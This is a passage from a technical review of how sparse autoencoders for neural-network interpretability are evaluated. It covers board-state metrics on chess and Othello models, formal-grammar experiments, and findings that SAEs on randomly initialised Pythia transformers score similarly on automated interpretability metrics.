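$$\mathrm{Cov} = \max_t \ \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_i F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

A coverage of 1 would mean that every property has a latent that is on exactly when the property holds.

Board reconstruction lets latents work together. On 1,000 games, the team recorded every property that each latent predicts with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they rebuilt each position by a simple rule: a property counts as true if any latent recorded for it is on. With $P_t(x)$ for the rebuilt board and $b(x)$ for the real one, the score is

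$$\mathrm{Rec} = \max_t \ \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} F_1\big(P_t(x);\, b(x)\big)$$

where $D$ is the set of test positions. Empty squares don't count, so an SAE with no precise latents scores zero. (The formulas printed in the 2024 paper put the choice of $t$ inside the sums. Its text describes trying each threshold and keeping the best overall score, and Cao and colleagues also compute coverage at a single threshold.)

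Karvonen and colleagues based the 0.95 rule on what they expected of an interpretable latent, which is that it would be reliable when it is on but would not be on every time the property holds. A latent for a common arrangement of several pieces would behave this way. They warn that another way of rebuilding the board could give quite different results.

### A knight on f3, worked by hand

Take 1,000 invented positions, of which 200 have a white knight on f3. At threshold 0, latent A is on in 170 positions, and 150 of those have the knight. Its precision is 0.88, its recall is 0.75, and

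$$F_1 = \frac{300}{300 + 20 + 50} = 0.81$$

At threshold 0.2, latent A is active in only 122 positions, 120 of which have the knight. Precision rises to 0.98, but recall falls to 0.60 and F1 to 0.75. Threshold 0 is therefore better for coverage, and the property scores 0.81. For reconstruction, latent A can't be used at threshold 0, because its precision there is below 0.95, but it can be used at 0.2.

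The example also has a latent B, which is on when White has both a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3. It is on in 70 positions, all of them with the knight, and latent A misses 50 of these at threshold 0.2. As a classifier for the knight alone, latent B has an F1 of only 0.52, so it does not raise coverage. It does improve the reconstruction, because it identifies the knight in those 50 positions. Together the two latents find 170 of the 200 knights with 2 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.91.

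Karvonen and colleagues explain that reconstruction can be high while coverage is middling because many of their latents respond precisely to a configuration of squares, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. None of these latents classifies a single square well, but enough of them together recover most of the board.

### What the SAEs recovered

The table gives the best score that Karvonen and colleagues obtained with each technique on the contents of the board.

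| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random-weights model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An SAE that never saw a board or a label therefore learned latents from which a crude rule can rebuild most of a chess position and nearly all of an Othello one. This is much stronger evidence than the synthetic tests provided, because the network chose how to store the information. (An appendix table in the same paper gives lower chess figures, 0.67 for reconstruction and 0.41 for coverage, so the direction of the gap between them is more certain than its size.)

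The team took the remaining gap between SAEs and linear probes as a sign that SAEs miss some of what the model represents. That may be right, but the comparison favours the probes. A probe learns from labels how to weigh all 512 numbers for each square, while the reconstruction rule depends only on whether any high-precision latent is on. The latents could contain some of the missing information in a form that the rule can't use.

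The Othello coverage figure also needs a correction. Cao and colleagues, who reused the 2024 evaluation code, noticed that it leaves out empty squares but still divides by 192, the number of properties when empty squares are included. Only 128 properties can add to the score, so Othello coverage cannot exceed 0.667. They kept the uncorrected values to stay comparable with the 2024 paper, which implies that the 2024 figures have the same ceiling. If so, the trained model's 0.52 would be 0.78 on a scale that reaches 1, and a single latent would track the average Othello property better than the table suggests.

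### The random-weights control

The top row of the table shows results for SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained on copies of the models with random weights. Reconstruction fell to 0.01 in chess and 0.08 in Othello. They concluded that the SAEs' scores on the trained models come from structure that the models learned.

For chess, this result depends on which pieces are counted. Early in a game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so a latent that merely registers an early move number can "predict" them. The team therefore excluded pieces on their starting squares. They tested the effect of this choice on an SAE trained after the chess model's first layer, where linear probes find very little information about the board. The SAE scores 0.01 with the exclusion and 0.52 without it, and the higher score could be mistaken for evidence that the first layer represents half the board.

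The exclusion doesn't apply to the strategic properties, and there the control gives mixed results:

| Property | Reconstruction, trained | Reconstruction, random | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En passant capture available | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Player can give check | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
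| Player still has a queen | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player may still castle | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Square is under threat | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The en passant row is the most convincing. This pawn capture is available only when an enemy pawn has just moved two squares and landed beside one's own, so a latent that detects it must depend on where the pawns are. The perfect scores for check are less convincing because chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, and the model may only have to carry forward a symbol from a few characters back.

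Training barely raises the score for the queen. Karvonen and colleagues explain that scores on the random model can be high when a property correlates with the move number or with patterns in the text. Players nearly always have a queen early on, and castling appears in the notation as a distinctive string. The trained model's 0.97 is therefore no evidence that the SAE found a learned feature for the queen, though it may have found one. Seeing this requires comparing the score with the random model's.

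Coverage has another weakness, which a short calculation brings out. A latent that is always on has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share $p$ of positions where the property holds. Its F1 is therefore

$$\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

If a player could give check in 35% of positions, an always-on latent would score 0.52, the same as the SAE's coverage on the random model. The linear probe for this property scored 0.19 on the random model, which suggests that the SAE's 0.52 mostly reflects how common the property is. The SAE's 0.54 on the trained model would then be only 0.02 above the score of an always-on latent.

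The same floor may account for the random model's score of 0.27 in Othello. Discs fill a little more than half the board on average over a game, so each player owns a given square about 27% of the time. An always-on latent would score about 0.42 on such a property, and dividing by 192 instead of 128 lowers this to 0.28. The reconstruction score largely avoids this problem because an always-on latent passes the 0.95 rule only for properties that almost always hold, so it is the better of the two scores for comparing trained and random networks.

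Karvonen and colleagues reported this control only for their new scores. It shows that a score based on known answers can distinguish a trained network from a random one, but not whether the usual scores can. Later work tested that on language models.

### Telling one SAE from another

The team also found that L0 and loss recovered, the two usual scores in their comparison, broadly identify the SAEs that best capture the board state. Coverage and reconstruction were highest at the bend in the curve of loss recovered against L0, where adding more active latents stops helping much. The latents that made the most sense on inspection came from the same region.

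Within that region, SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on the usual scores, L0 and loss recovered, but the larger ones did better on both board scores. P-annealing is a training method that gradually moves the sparsity penalty from the L1 sum towards a count of active latents. SAEs trained with it matched gated SAEs, which take more compute to train, on the usual scores and did better on the board scores. In some cases, gated SAEs had higher loss recovered than p-annealed ones with comparable coverage.

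Later comparisons of SAE designs gave mixed results. An appendix to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports no significant difference between Matryoshka SAEs and four older designs on the board scores when L0 is 150 or less, and somewhat worse results for Matryoshka above that. Matryoshka SAEs lead on several SAEBench metrics, but they may have little to gain on a list of squares, because their nested dictionaries are meant to separate general concepts from specific ones. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs on OthelloGPT, using one SAE of each with an L0 between 184 and 260, and got reconstruction scores from 0.464 to 0.938. Some of that spread may come from differences in training, because five of the SAEs were the ones released in 2024 and the team trained the other three on rescaled activations. Even so, one can tell very little from L0 alone about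 how much of the board an SAE has captured.

Other researchers have since used this kind of test in their own work. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) uses the board reconstruction score. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of the chess model Maia-2, chooses its SAEs by how well their best latents classify 93 labelled chess concepts, on the grounds that reconstruction loss does not show whether a dictionary captures chess concepts.

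### Nine features out of 180

A few months earlier, a report by Aizi had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Aizi trained an OthelloGPT and then linear probes for "empty", "own" and "enemy" on each of the 64 squares. All 192 probes were good classifiers except the 12 for the four central squares, which left 180 features that an SAE might be expected to find. The SAE found 9 of them, where a feature counted as found if a latent had an AUROC above 0.9 for it (AUROC is another name for AUC, here for ranking positions with the property above those without it).

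All nine were for empty squares, which are the easy part of the task because a square outside the centre is empty until its token appears in the list of moves. The best latent for disc colour reached 0.86, and it was for a corner, where discs never flip. Nearly all the properties that require tracking flips were missing. After readers suggested changes, Aizi separated the encoder's weights from the decoder's and tried earlier layers, and the count rose to 33.

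How can one study find 9 features out of 180 and another rebuild 95% of the board? The training differed in several ways:

- Aizi's OthelloGPT made an illegal prediction about 5% of the time, against 0.01% for the original, and its probes had a 10% error rate.
- The SAE had 1,024 latents, where the later ones had 4,096 or 8,192.
- It trained on about 21 million activations, counting repeats, where the later ones trained on 300 million.

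All of this probably lowered the count. But another team trained SAEs of various sizes on Li's original model, also at layer 6, and reported very similar results, so model quality can't be the main explanation.

The definitions explain more of the difference between the two studies. Suppose that a latent is on in half of the positions where a square is "mine", and never on otherwise. Its precision is perfect, so the reconstruction rule can use it. But its AUROC is only 0.75, because in the other half of those positions it is off, just as it is when the square is not "mine". To reach 0.9 it would have to be on in 80% of them. Aizi's test therefore rejects the latents for configurations of several squares, which produce most of the high reconstruction score. Aizi found some of these, including one that is on when five squares in a row all hold white discs. The successes counted in the two studies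 also don't overlap, because Karvonen and colleagues ignored empty squares and all nine of Aizi's original finds were for empty squares.

The results are compatible. The latents contain the information about the board, but they don't divide much of it square by square, the way a person or the probes would. The sparsity penalty favours latents for configurations of squares. If discs on neighbouring squares often have the same colour, a single latent for the group incurs a smaller penalty than one for each square. This resembles the "mammal except pig" problem, in which a better loss comes with a worse list of concepts. For someone hoping to find one particular concept in a language model, Aizi's count is more relevant, because nobody would know which latents to combine.

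He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reported success on Othello at about the same time, by yet another standard. They used a smaller model with 6 layers and 128 dimensions, and trained a separate dictionary on the output of each attention module and MLP instead of on the residual stream. They found latents of every type that probing had revealed, such as "f-1 is the opponent's piece", "c-3 is empty" and "b-3 is legal", but did not report how many squares had one.

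Their study adds evidence that latents take part in the model's computation. They traced one MLP latent, which responds when a particular disc has flipped to the current player's colour, back to three attention latents in the layer below. These respond to three successive moves along a line, and the MLP combines them roughly like a logical "and", as the rule for flipping requires. They acknowledge that they present only a few cases with clean structure. In another circuit, the three main contributors explained only a small part of the latent's value, although most of the other contributors had the same or a similar meaning.

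### Models trained on formal grammars

A grammar can supply known answers, as a game can. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained two-layer transformers on three artificial languages: matched brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions with the operator before its arguments, and a small fragment of English. Each language's rules determine what a model should track, such as how many brackets are still open or how many expressions the arithmetic operators still need.

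One SAE latent for the arithmetic language is active exactly when one more expression would complete the sequence. SAEs for the English fragment have latents for each part of speech, including one that is active only on adjectives.

These successes depended heavily on the training settings. Menon and colleagues put each SAE's reconstruction back into the model and measured how often the model still produced valid strings. On arithmetic, TopK SAEs averaged 99.9% with no normalisation and 0% when the team normalised both inputs and reconstructions. None of the four normalisation schemes was best throughout. SAEs with an L1 penalty averaged at most 1.1% on English under any of the schemes, and they consistently failed to yield interpretable latents.

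The team then tested whether the model uses the latents by fixing a latent at a chosen value while the model generated text. If the model used the arithmetic latent as a signal that one expression was missing, forcing the latent to its maximum should have made the model stop after one. It had no effect, and in the printed examples the model still wrote exactly as many expressions as the grammar required, whether one, two, four or eight. Fixing the adjective latent made no visible difference either. A latent can therefore match a true variable of the task almost perfectly without controlling what the model writes, so the match alone does not establish the latent's role. Perhaps the model keeps other copies of the variable, or perhaps the SAE's direction is only correlated with the one the model uses.

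Zhang had better results on 6×6 Othello, where changing the values of chosen latents altered the model's predicted moves as expected. This held for latents that track the board and for latents that track which moves have occurred. Zhang ran only six such experiments, two on SAEs and four on a related kind of dictionary that replaces an MLP, and all used the same game. The difference in results may come from training. Menon and colleagues trained their SAEs to reconstruct activations, while Zhang trained SAEs to preserve the model's predictions, which favours directions that affect the output. Menon and colleagues also tried an extra loss term that rewards predictable effects on the output. It produced latents that control the text, but only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs in the English fragment, and strong interventions made the text ungrammatical.

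### The choice of properties

Every score in this section depends on a list that a researcher wrote, and that list can be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this dependence as a limitation.

The known answers may include properties that the model doesn't represent, which would lower the SAE's score even if the SAE works well. Linear probes partly guard against this. In chess, they score 0.98 on the contents of the board, but only 0.68 on forks, 0.67 on pins and 0.66 on whether the player can capture the queen. The SAE's low scores on pins and forks are therefore hard to interpret. The contents of the board are a much safer test, especially in Othello, where Baldwin's edits show that the model uses them.

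The list may also omit things that the model represents. Many of the chess and Othello latents respond to surface features of the input, such as particular tokens, and the board scores don't count these latents. They also wouldn't count a latent for a useful concept that no chess player has named. Coverage could therefore be low because the SAE found the model's own concepts and the researcher listed different ones.

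When properties are added after looking at the latents, the latents may actually track something simpler. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, looked for latents that track whether a disc is stable, meaning that no later move can flip it. They found candidates, mostly in layers 2 to 4 of an OthelloGPT, but the results varied between training runs. They also concede that the latents may respond to simpler properties, such as whether corners and edges are occupied. A disc in a corner is always stable, so no score could distinguish a latent that tracks stability there from one that tracks occupancy.

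Zhang instead started from the latents and looked for rules that describe them. For each latent with enough data, Zhang fitted a decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions) to predict when the latent is active from about 700 facts about the game. The tree had an F1 above 0.99 for 35.8% of the SAE's latents in the first layer, but for only 6.8% in the sixth and last layer. More flexible classifiers rarely helped. The main limitation was the list of facts, which was inadequate for 13% to 20% of latents even though it was far longer than a list of squares. Some of the cleanest rules also have little to do with the board. For example, the rule for one SAE latent, which is active until someone plays on square 16, just restates the input.

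The objection limits what an absolute score can mean. A coverage of 0.48 doesn't show that the SAE found 48% of the model's features, because nobody knows how many features the model has or whether they correspond to squares. Comparisons between SAEs are more reliable. If two SAEs trained on the same activations are scored against the same list and one recovers far more of it, the list's incompleteness is unlikely to explain the difference, provided that probes can read the listed properties from those activations. The 2024 study compared SAEs of different sizes in this way, and L0 and loss recovered did not distinguish them.

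## Random transformers score like trained ones, 2025 to 2026

The random networks in the chess and Othello study failed a test that depends on knowing the board. Language models have no comparable set of known answers, so people who train SAEs on them rely on explained variance, loss recovered and auto-interpretability. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), at the University of Bristol, found that these scores mostly do not fall when the network is random. They released the result in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. A revised version appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

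### Five versions of one model

The experiment used Pythia, a family of open language models, at five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The team prepared each model in five conditions:

- Trained: the released model, unchanged.
- Re-randomised, embeddings kept: Gaussian noise replaces every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the original. The exceptions are the matrix that turns tokens into vectors at the start and the one that turns vectors into predictions at the end.
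- Re-randomised, embeddings included: noise replaces those two matrices as well.
- Step 0: the checkpoint that Pythia's developers saved before any training.
- Control: the trained model, but with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so the same word enters as a different vector every time it occurs.

Re-randomising keeps the overall scale of each weight matrix but destroys the arrangement of the weights within it. The step 0 network also differs from the trained one in scale, because weights can grow a great deal during training. The control keeps the trained weights, but its input no longer depends on the words in the text. No description of those words can therefore predict when a latent is active, so the team expected the control's auto-interpretability score to be at chance. In the other four conditions, a token always enters the network as the same vector, even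 where that vector is random.

The team trained the SAEs normally in every condition. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* later did the reverse, holding parts of the SAE at random values. The team used TopK SAEs on the residual stream, with an expansion factor of 64 and 32 active latents, and trained each on 100 million tokens of RedPajama, a public text collection. They covered every layer of the smaller models, every second layer of Pythia-1B and every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B. Pythia-6.9B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so each of its SAEs has 262,144 latents.

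For each SAE, 100 latents were drawn at random. Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, wrote a description of each latent and then acted as the judge in the fuzzing task, where guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The ICLR version also reports detection scores.

### The results, score by score

On fuzzing, the random networks scored about as well as the trained one, while the control scored at chance. Heap and colleagues present these results mainly as curves, but an unsigned online summary of their paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, gives scores for Pythia-6.9B of 0.79 for the trained network, 0.87 to 0.88 for the three random ones and 0.50 for the control. As a rough check, an appendix to the paper lists scores for 16 latents per condition, two from each of eight layers. These average 0.85 for the trained network, between 0.84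 and 0.87 for the random networks, and 0.49 for the control.

If the summary's figures are right, the trained network scored 0.08 lower than the random ones, and "similar" understates the difference. The printed scores of the trained network's latents have a standard deviation of about 0.11, so an average over 100 latents should be accurate to about 0.01. Sampling error would then be far too small to explain the gap, and fuzzing would be distinguishing the trained network from the random ones, though in the wrong direction.

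Explained variance and the cosine similarity between each activation and its reconstruction both measure reconstruction quality. On both scores, the random networks were again much closer to the trained one than to the control, which often scored far lower. The control's reconstruction error also tended to grow from layer to layer, while the error in the other conditions shrank. Heap and colleagues suggest that Gaussian noise is hard to reconstruct because it has, in a sense, the least structure of any input. The re-randomised networks also resembled the trained one more than the step-0 network did, especially in the summed activity of the latents in larger models. One would expect this if these scores depend partly on the scale of the weights, which re-randomising preserves.

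Loss recovered can't be used on a random network at all. A random network predicts the next token badly whether it runs on its own activations, on the SAE's reconstruction or on zeros. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so blind guessing gives a loss of about 10.8. Suppose a random network has a normal loss of 11.00, a loss of 10.90 with zeros and a loss of 10.98 with the reconstruction. The formula gives

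$$\frac{10.98 - 10.90}{11.00 - 10.90} = 0.8$$

Changing the middle figure by 0.02 would raise the score to 1, but the network would be just as useless. Heap and colleagues therefore interpret this score only for the trained model, where it is similar to values other SAE researchers have reported.

The paper repeatedly compares results by noting that random networks are closer to the trained network than the control is. But the control is an extreme case with no link between words and activations, so almost any network that gives each token a consistent vector would look good beside it. The control does show that the judge cannot score well on just any latent, which rules out one trivial explanation of the high scores.

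### Model size and training settings

According to the online summary of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fuzzing scores separate the trained network from the random ones on Pythia-70M, but the gap closes as the models grow. The summary describes this as consistent with the results for the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023. The agreement is partial, because the shuffled network in that study did better on the activation-based score.

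Fuzzing scores rose with model size in every condition except the control. Heap and colleagues suspect that latents become more specific as the SAE grows, which makes them easier to describe. The expansion factor is fixed, so a larger model gets a larger SAE. The SAEs for Pythia-70M have 32,768 latents, fewer than there are tokens in the vocabulary, while those for Pythia-6.9B have about five latents for every token. A large SAE therefore has ample room for latents that each respond to a single token.

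Dictionary size probably doesn't fully explain the similar scores. The team also trained deliberately small SAEs on Pythia-1B, with an expansion factor of 2 and only 4 active latents. These reconstructed activations clearly worse than the standard SAEs, but their auto-interpretability scores stayed close on both trained and random networks. Dictionary size could still contribute, since even 4,096 latents could cover many of the most common tokens. The results also show that a latent can be easy to describe even when its SAE reconstructs activations poorly.

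Other runs tested whether the main result depended on the settings:

- On Pythia-160M, the team varied the expansion factor from 16 to 128 and the number of active latents from 16 to 32. The order of the conditions stayed the same.
- On Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, they trained on a billion tokens, ten times the usual amount, and saw the same pattern.
- On Pythia-1B, they compared a million training tokens with a billion. With a million, explained variance and loss recovered were much lower. Auto-interpretability was only slightly lower in the earliest layers but dropped sharply in later ones.
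- On Pythia-70M, they repeated the experiment with five random seeds to estimate the uncertainty.

With these runs, the team answers the objection that it undertrained its SAEs, at least for models up to a billion parameters. None of the runs used Pythia-6.9B, where the random networks did best relative to the trained one. Computing time is a likely reason, since that model took about 350 of the 435 GPU-hours for the final experiments. Heap and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one family of models and one dataset, and used only one language model to write the descriptions.

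### What the latents respond to

The printed examples from Pythia-6.9B help explain the result. In the network with everything re-randomised, a latent from layer 20 is active on "Stark" in text about Starkville, a lighting firm called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. In the network that keeps the trained embeddings, a latent from layer 28 is active on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. The step-0 network has a latent for "papers" and another for "trainers", which is active both when the word means sports shoes and in "task trainers" in a report about simulation products. Each of these latents responds to a token wherever it appears, regardless of its meaning.

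Latents from the control follow no visible rule. One is most active on a hyphen, on "un" and on "the" in three unrelated texts. The model used to describe the latents produced only vague summaries, such as function words and "occasionally nouns".

The trained network has token latents too. In layer 0, one responds to "Security" and another to the "intim" of "intimidation". Later layers also contain a different kind of latent, such as one in layer 8 that responds to "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic development bodies. One in layer 16 responds to numbers in street addresses, mostly European ones, and scores 0.96. One in layer 20 responds to parts of the names Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. Llama described it as covering fragments of surnames, and it scored 0.90, although the printed examples suggest a narrower category, perhaps the names of actresses.

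Two latents from layer 28 show how a random network can score higher than a trained one. In the trained network, one latent is active in the middle of "Procter" where the text is about Procter & Gamble. The printed description mentions only short fragments of words, not the company, and the score is 0.71. In the re-randomised network with trained embeddings, another latent is active on the ampersand. Llama described it as the ampersand, and the score is a perfect 1.00. The trained network's latent is arguably more interesting, but a latent for one symbol is much easier to describe.

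### Token distribution entropy

To measure this difference across many latents, Heap and colleagues computed how widely each latent's activity is spread over the vocabulary. They took the texts that activate the latent most strongly, the same ones Llama used to write the description, and added up the latent's activity on each token. If $a_v$ is the total for token $v$, the token's share is

$$p_v = \frac{a_v}{\sum_u a_u}$$

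and the entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0. A latent with 90% of its activity on "small" and 10% on "large" has an entropy of 0.33, and one with its activity divided evenly among five tokens has an entropy of 1.61. The values printed for individual latents run from 0 to 0.74. They seem to be on a compressed scale, because latents in the control that are active on dozens of unrelated tokens have values of only about 0.5.

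Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained network but stayed low throughout the random ones, so the random networks' late latents were as tied to particular tokens as their early ones. The 80 printed latents show the same pattern. The table gives their scores and entropies, each averaged over eight latents.

| | Fuzzing, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
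|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In the early layers of this small sample, the trained network scores highest and has an entropy close to the random networks'. In the later layers, its latents spread over many more tokens and its score falls below theirs. Averaging over all layers hides both changes because they cancel out.

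High entropy alone does not show that a latent is meaningful. In the later layers, the trained network and the control have the same average entropy, but only the trained network's latents can be described. The ICLR version therefore plots each latent's entropy against its fuzzing score. In the control, entropy is high, scores are low and the two are unrelated. In the random networks, scores fall as entropy rises, and descriptions usually fail for latents that respond to more than a few tokens. The trained network shows a weaker form of this trend, but it also has a group of latents that respond to many tokens and are still well described. Among the printed examples, 4 of the trained network's 16 latents have an entropy above 0.4 and a score above 0.8, while none of the 48 latents from random networks has an entropy above 0.4.

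That group is the study's clearest evidence of something that only training produced. It also repeats at scale a result from Bricken and colleagues, who separated single-token latents from the rest and found that the trained network's advantage lies in the latents that respond to more than one token.

Heap and colleagues describe entropy as a sign of abstractness, not a direct measure of it. Entropy depends on which tokens a latent is active on, but not on whether the latent ignores other occurrences of the same token. A latent that was active on "hawk" only in discussions of foreign policy would have to use context, but its entropy would be 0, the same as that of a latent active on every "hawk". One latent in layer 8 of the trained network may be like this. It is active on "you", mostly in advertising and advice, and its entropy is only 0.06. Counting low-entropy latents as trivial would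 therefore understate what the trained network has learned.

The printed examples also raise a doubt about fuzzing. Several descriptions have high scores but do not match the texts beside them. One latent from a re-randomised network is active on "cou" in "couple" and in the French "parcourez", but its description is about polite expressions of gratitude and scores 0.95. A step-0 latent is active on "Sant" in "Santorini" and "Santini", but its description is about past-tense verbs and scores 0.92. The appendix may have paired some descriptions with the wrong texts. Alternatively, if the judge sees several texts at once and the correct ones all mark the same few letters, it could spot the pattern without using the description. The control could not reveal this problem, because its latents have no such pattern. Giving the judge another latent's description would test whether the score depends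 on the description.

### What changed between the two versions

The design of the experiment stayed the same between January 2025 and the ICLR version, but its target moved from SAEs to the scores.

The first version of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reported that random and trained transformers yield "similarly interpretable" latents across model sizes and layers. It said this suggested that SAEs give limited insight into the computation a model has learned. The revised abstract reports similar scores rather than similarly interpretable latents, and only "in many settings". It concludes that a high average score does not by itself guarantee that an SAE has recovered learned features that matter to the computation. The revised version also says that SAEs may capture more from trained transformers than from random ones, and that its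 results are not evidence against this.

The narrower claim fits the evidence better. The entropy results, which were already in the first version, contradict the idea that the latents themselves are alike. The extra training runs, the detection scores and the plot of entropy against fuzzing strengthened the case against the average score but added no evidence against SAEs. The new title is still somewhat stronger than the abstract, because entropy is also an automated measure and does separate the two kinds of network.

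*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* recommends that researchers keep using the common scores as useful but insufficient proxies, routinely run a random baseline, and develop measures of abstractness.

### Replies from other researchers

The first version caused some alarm, and people compared it to the dead salmon. In a forum thread titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, most commenters accepted the data but disputed its implications for SAEs.

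One commenter pointed to the single-token latents in Anthropic's 2023 control and found that all three sample latents from a random network in the new paper's appendix were of the same kind. This commenter called the paper a valid contribution because it covered many layers of a much larger model. Another commenter blamed the evaluation method and bet that latents from random networks would be of much lower quality. A third reported that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers considered the results valid but thought the scoring procedure explained part of them.

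These objections agree with the paper's own entropy results, and the revised version comes close to adopting them, but they don't make the score trustworthy. If single-token latents can raise a random network's average to the level of a trained one, they could also be largely responsible for a high average on a trained network. Anyone reporting a high average would have to rule this out.

One commenter also offered a positive counterexample, a latent that tracks a token's position in the text, and said no SAE would find it in a random transformer. Nobody in the thread tested this, but the commenter made the right kind of claim by naming a particular latent and predicting its absence from the null model.

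## Why a random network yields readable latents, and what that proves

A random network has learned nothing, so any structure an SAE finds in it must come from the text, the architecture or the SAE itself. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* considers two explanations. Text may already be a sparse mixture of features that random layers preserve, or random layers may make activations look sparser than their input. Heap and colleagues tested both explanations on small models and found some support for each.

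### How random layers preserve sparse structure

Suppose that the input to a layer is a sum of a few feature directions plus a little noise:

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions, and $z$ lists the features' strengths, most of them zero. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

which has the same form. The list $z$ is unchanged, so the features are exactly as sparse as before. Feature $i$ now has the direction $Wd_i$, and noise with covariance $\Sigma$ now has covariance $W\Sigma W^\top$. An SAE trained after the layer can look for the same features as an SAE trained before it.

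This works in practice only if $W$ keeps the directions apart, which a random matrix does quite well in high dimensions. With $n$ outputs, it typically changes the cosine between two directions by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ or less, which is 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Pythia-6.9B.

The derivation fails for a ReLU, because the ReLU of a sum is not generally the sum of the ReLUs. But if $f$ is a ReLU network without biases, then $f(ad) = a f(d)$ for any positive $a$, so a feature that is active alone still has a single direction in the output, whatever its strength. This can fail when several features of similar strength are active together.

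Heap and colleagues illustrate this with three features squeezed into two dimensions. They drew 10,000 samples in which each feature's strength follows a Lomax distribution, where the chance of exceeding $t$ is $1/(1+t)$. Half the strengths are below 1, but one in a hundred is above 99, so a single feature usually dominates a large activation. The plotted points form three arms. The arms are still there after the points pass through a random two-layer network with eight hidden units, and fewer points lie between them, so the network seems to have sharpened the structure.

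### Do random layers add sparsity of their own?

Heap and colleagues generated data with the 2022 Conjecture recipe and passed it through a random two-layer network with 256 inputs, 1,024 hidden units and 256 outputs. They trained SAEs on the data before and after the network, and did the same with Gaussian noise of matching mean and variance. On the original data, they replicated the 2022 recovery result. They had no known directions to compare against for the network's output, so they measured how much of its variance the SAEs explained at each level of sparsity.

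Before the inputs passed through the random network, SAEs described the synthetic data much more sparsely than the noise at the same explained variance. Afterwards, the difference was small. The team interprets this to mean that a random network's output looks fairly sparse almost regardless of its input.

A less interesting effect could produce the same result. A random matrix with 1,024 rows and 256 columns stretches some directions about three times as far as others, so noise that varies equally in all directions before the multiplication varies unequally after it. An SAE can then explain more of the variance with fewer latents by concentrating on the stretched directions, even though the noise contains no features. One could rule this out by comparing the network's output with Gaussian noise that has the same covariance.

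The tests on word vectors have a similar difficulty. Heap and colleagues used GloVe, 400,000 word vectors that an older algorithm learned from which words occur together. The GloVe vectors were easier to describe sparsely than matching Gaussian noise, but the difference was smaller than with the synthetic data. Both the GloVe vectors and the noise became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random two-layer network. The GloVe test was run only once, while the synthetic test was run ten times.

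The team doesn't determine which mechanism matters more in a random transformer. They can't tell from their small networks, which have no attention or residual stream, because the residual stream gives a transformer a much simpler way to preserve its input.

### Token identity

Layers only add to the residual stream, so the current token's vector remains part of the sum at every depth, even if all the weights are random. Where the input to an MLP is mostly the token's own vector, the MLP's output also depends mostly on the token. An SAE can detect a word by detecting the combination of the token's vector and these MLP outputs.

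This is the sparsest case of the equation $x = Dz + \varepsilon$. The list $z$ has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, exactly one entry is active, and the context's contribution counts as noise. Because each feature stands for one token, a language model can easily guess its name.

The Pythia experiment supports this account. Latents were readable even in the networks with random embeddings, where a token's vector contains no information about meaning. They were unreadable only in the control, where a token has no fixed vector. The word-vector tests probably miss most of this effect because they present each word once. In running text, a common word appears many times, so it is useful for the autoencoder to dedicate a latent to it even if its vector is random.

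Trained networks also preserve token identity through many layers. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) compared activations from 38,000 prompts with the activations that single tokens produce on their own. In every model and layer they tried, an activation was very similar to that of some single token, and the prompt's own last token was often nearly the closest match. For a public set of SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI language model, they estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common token pairs.

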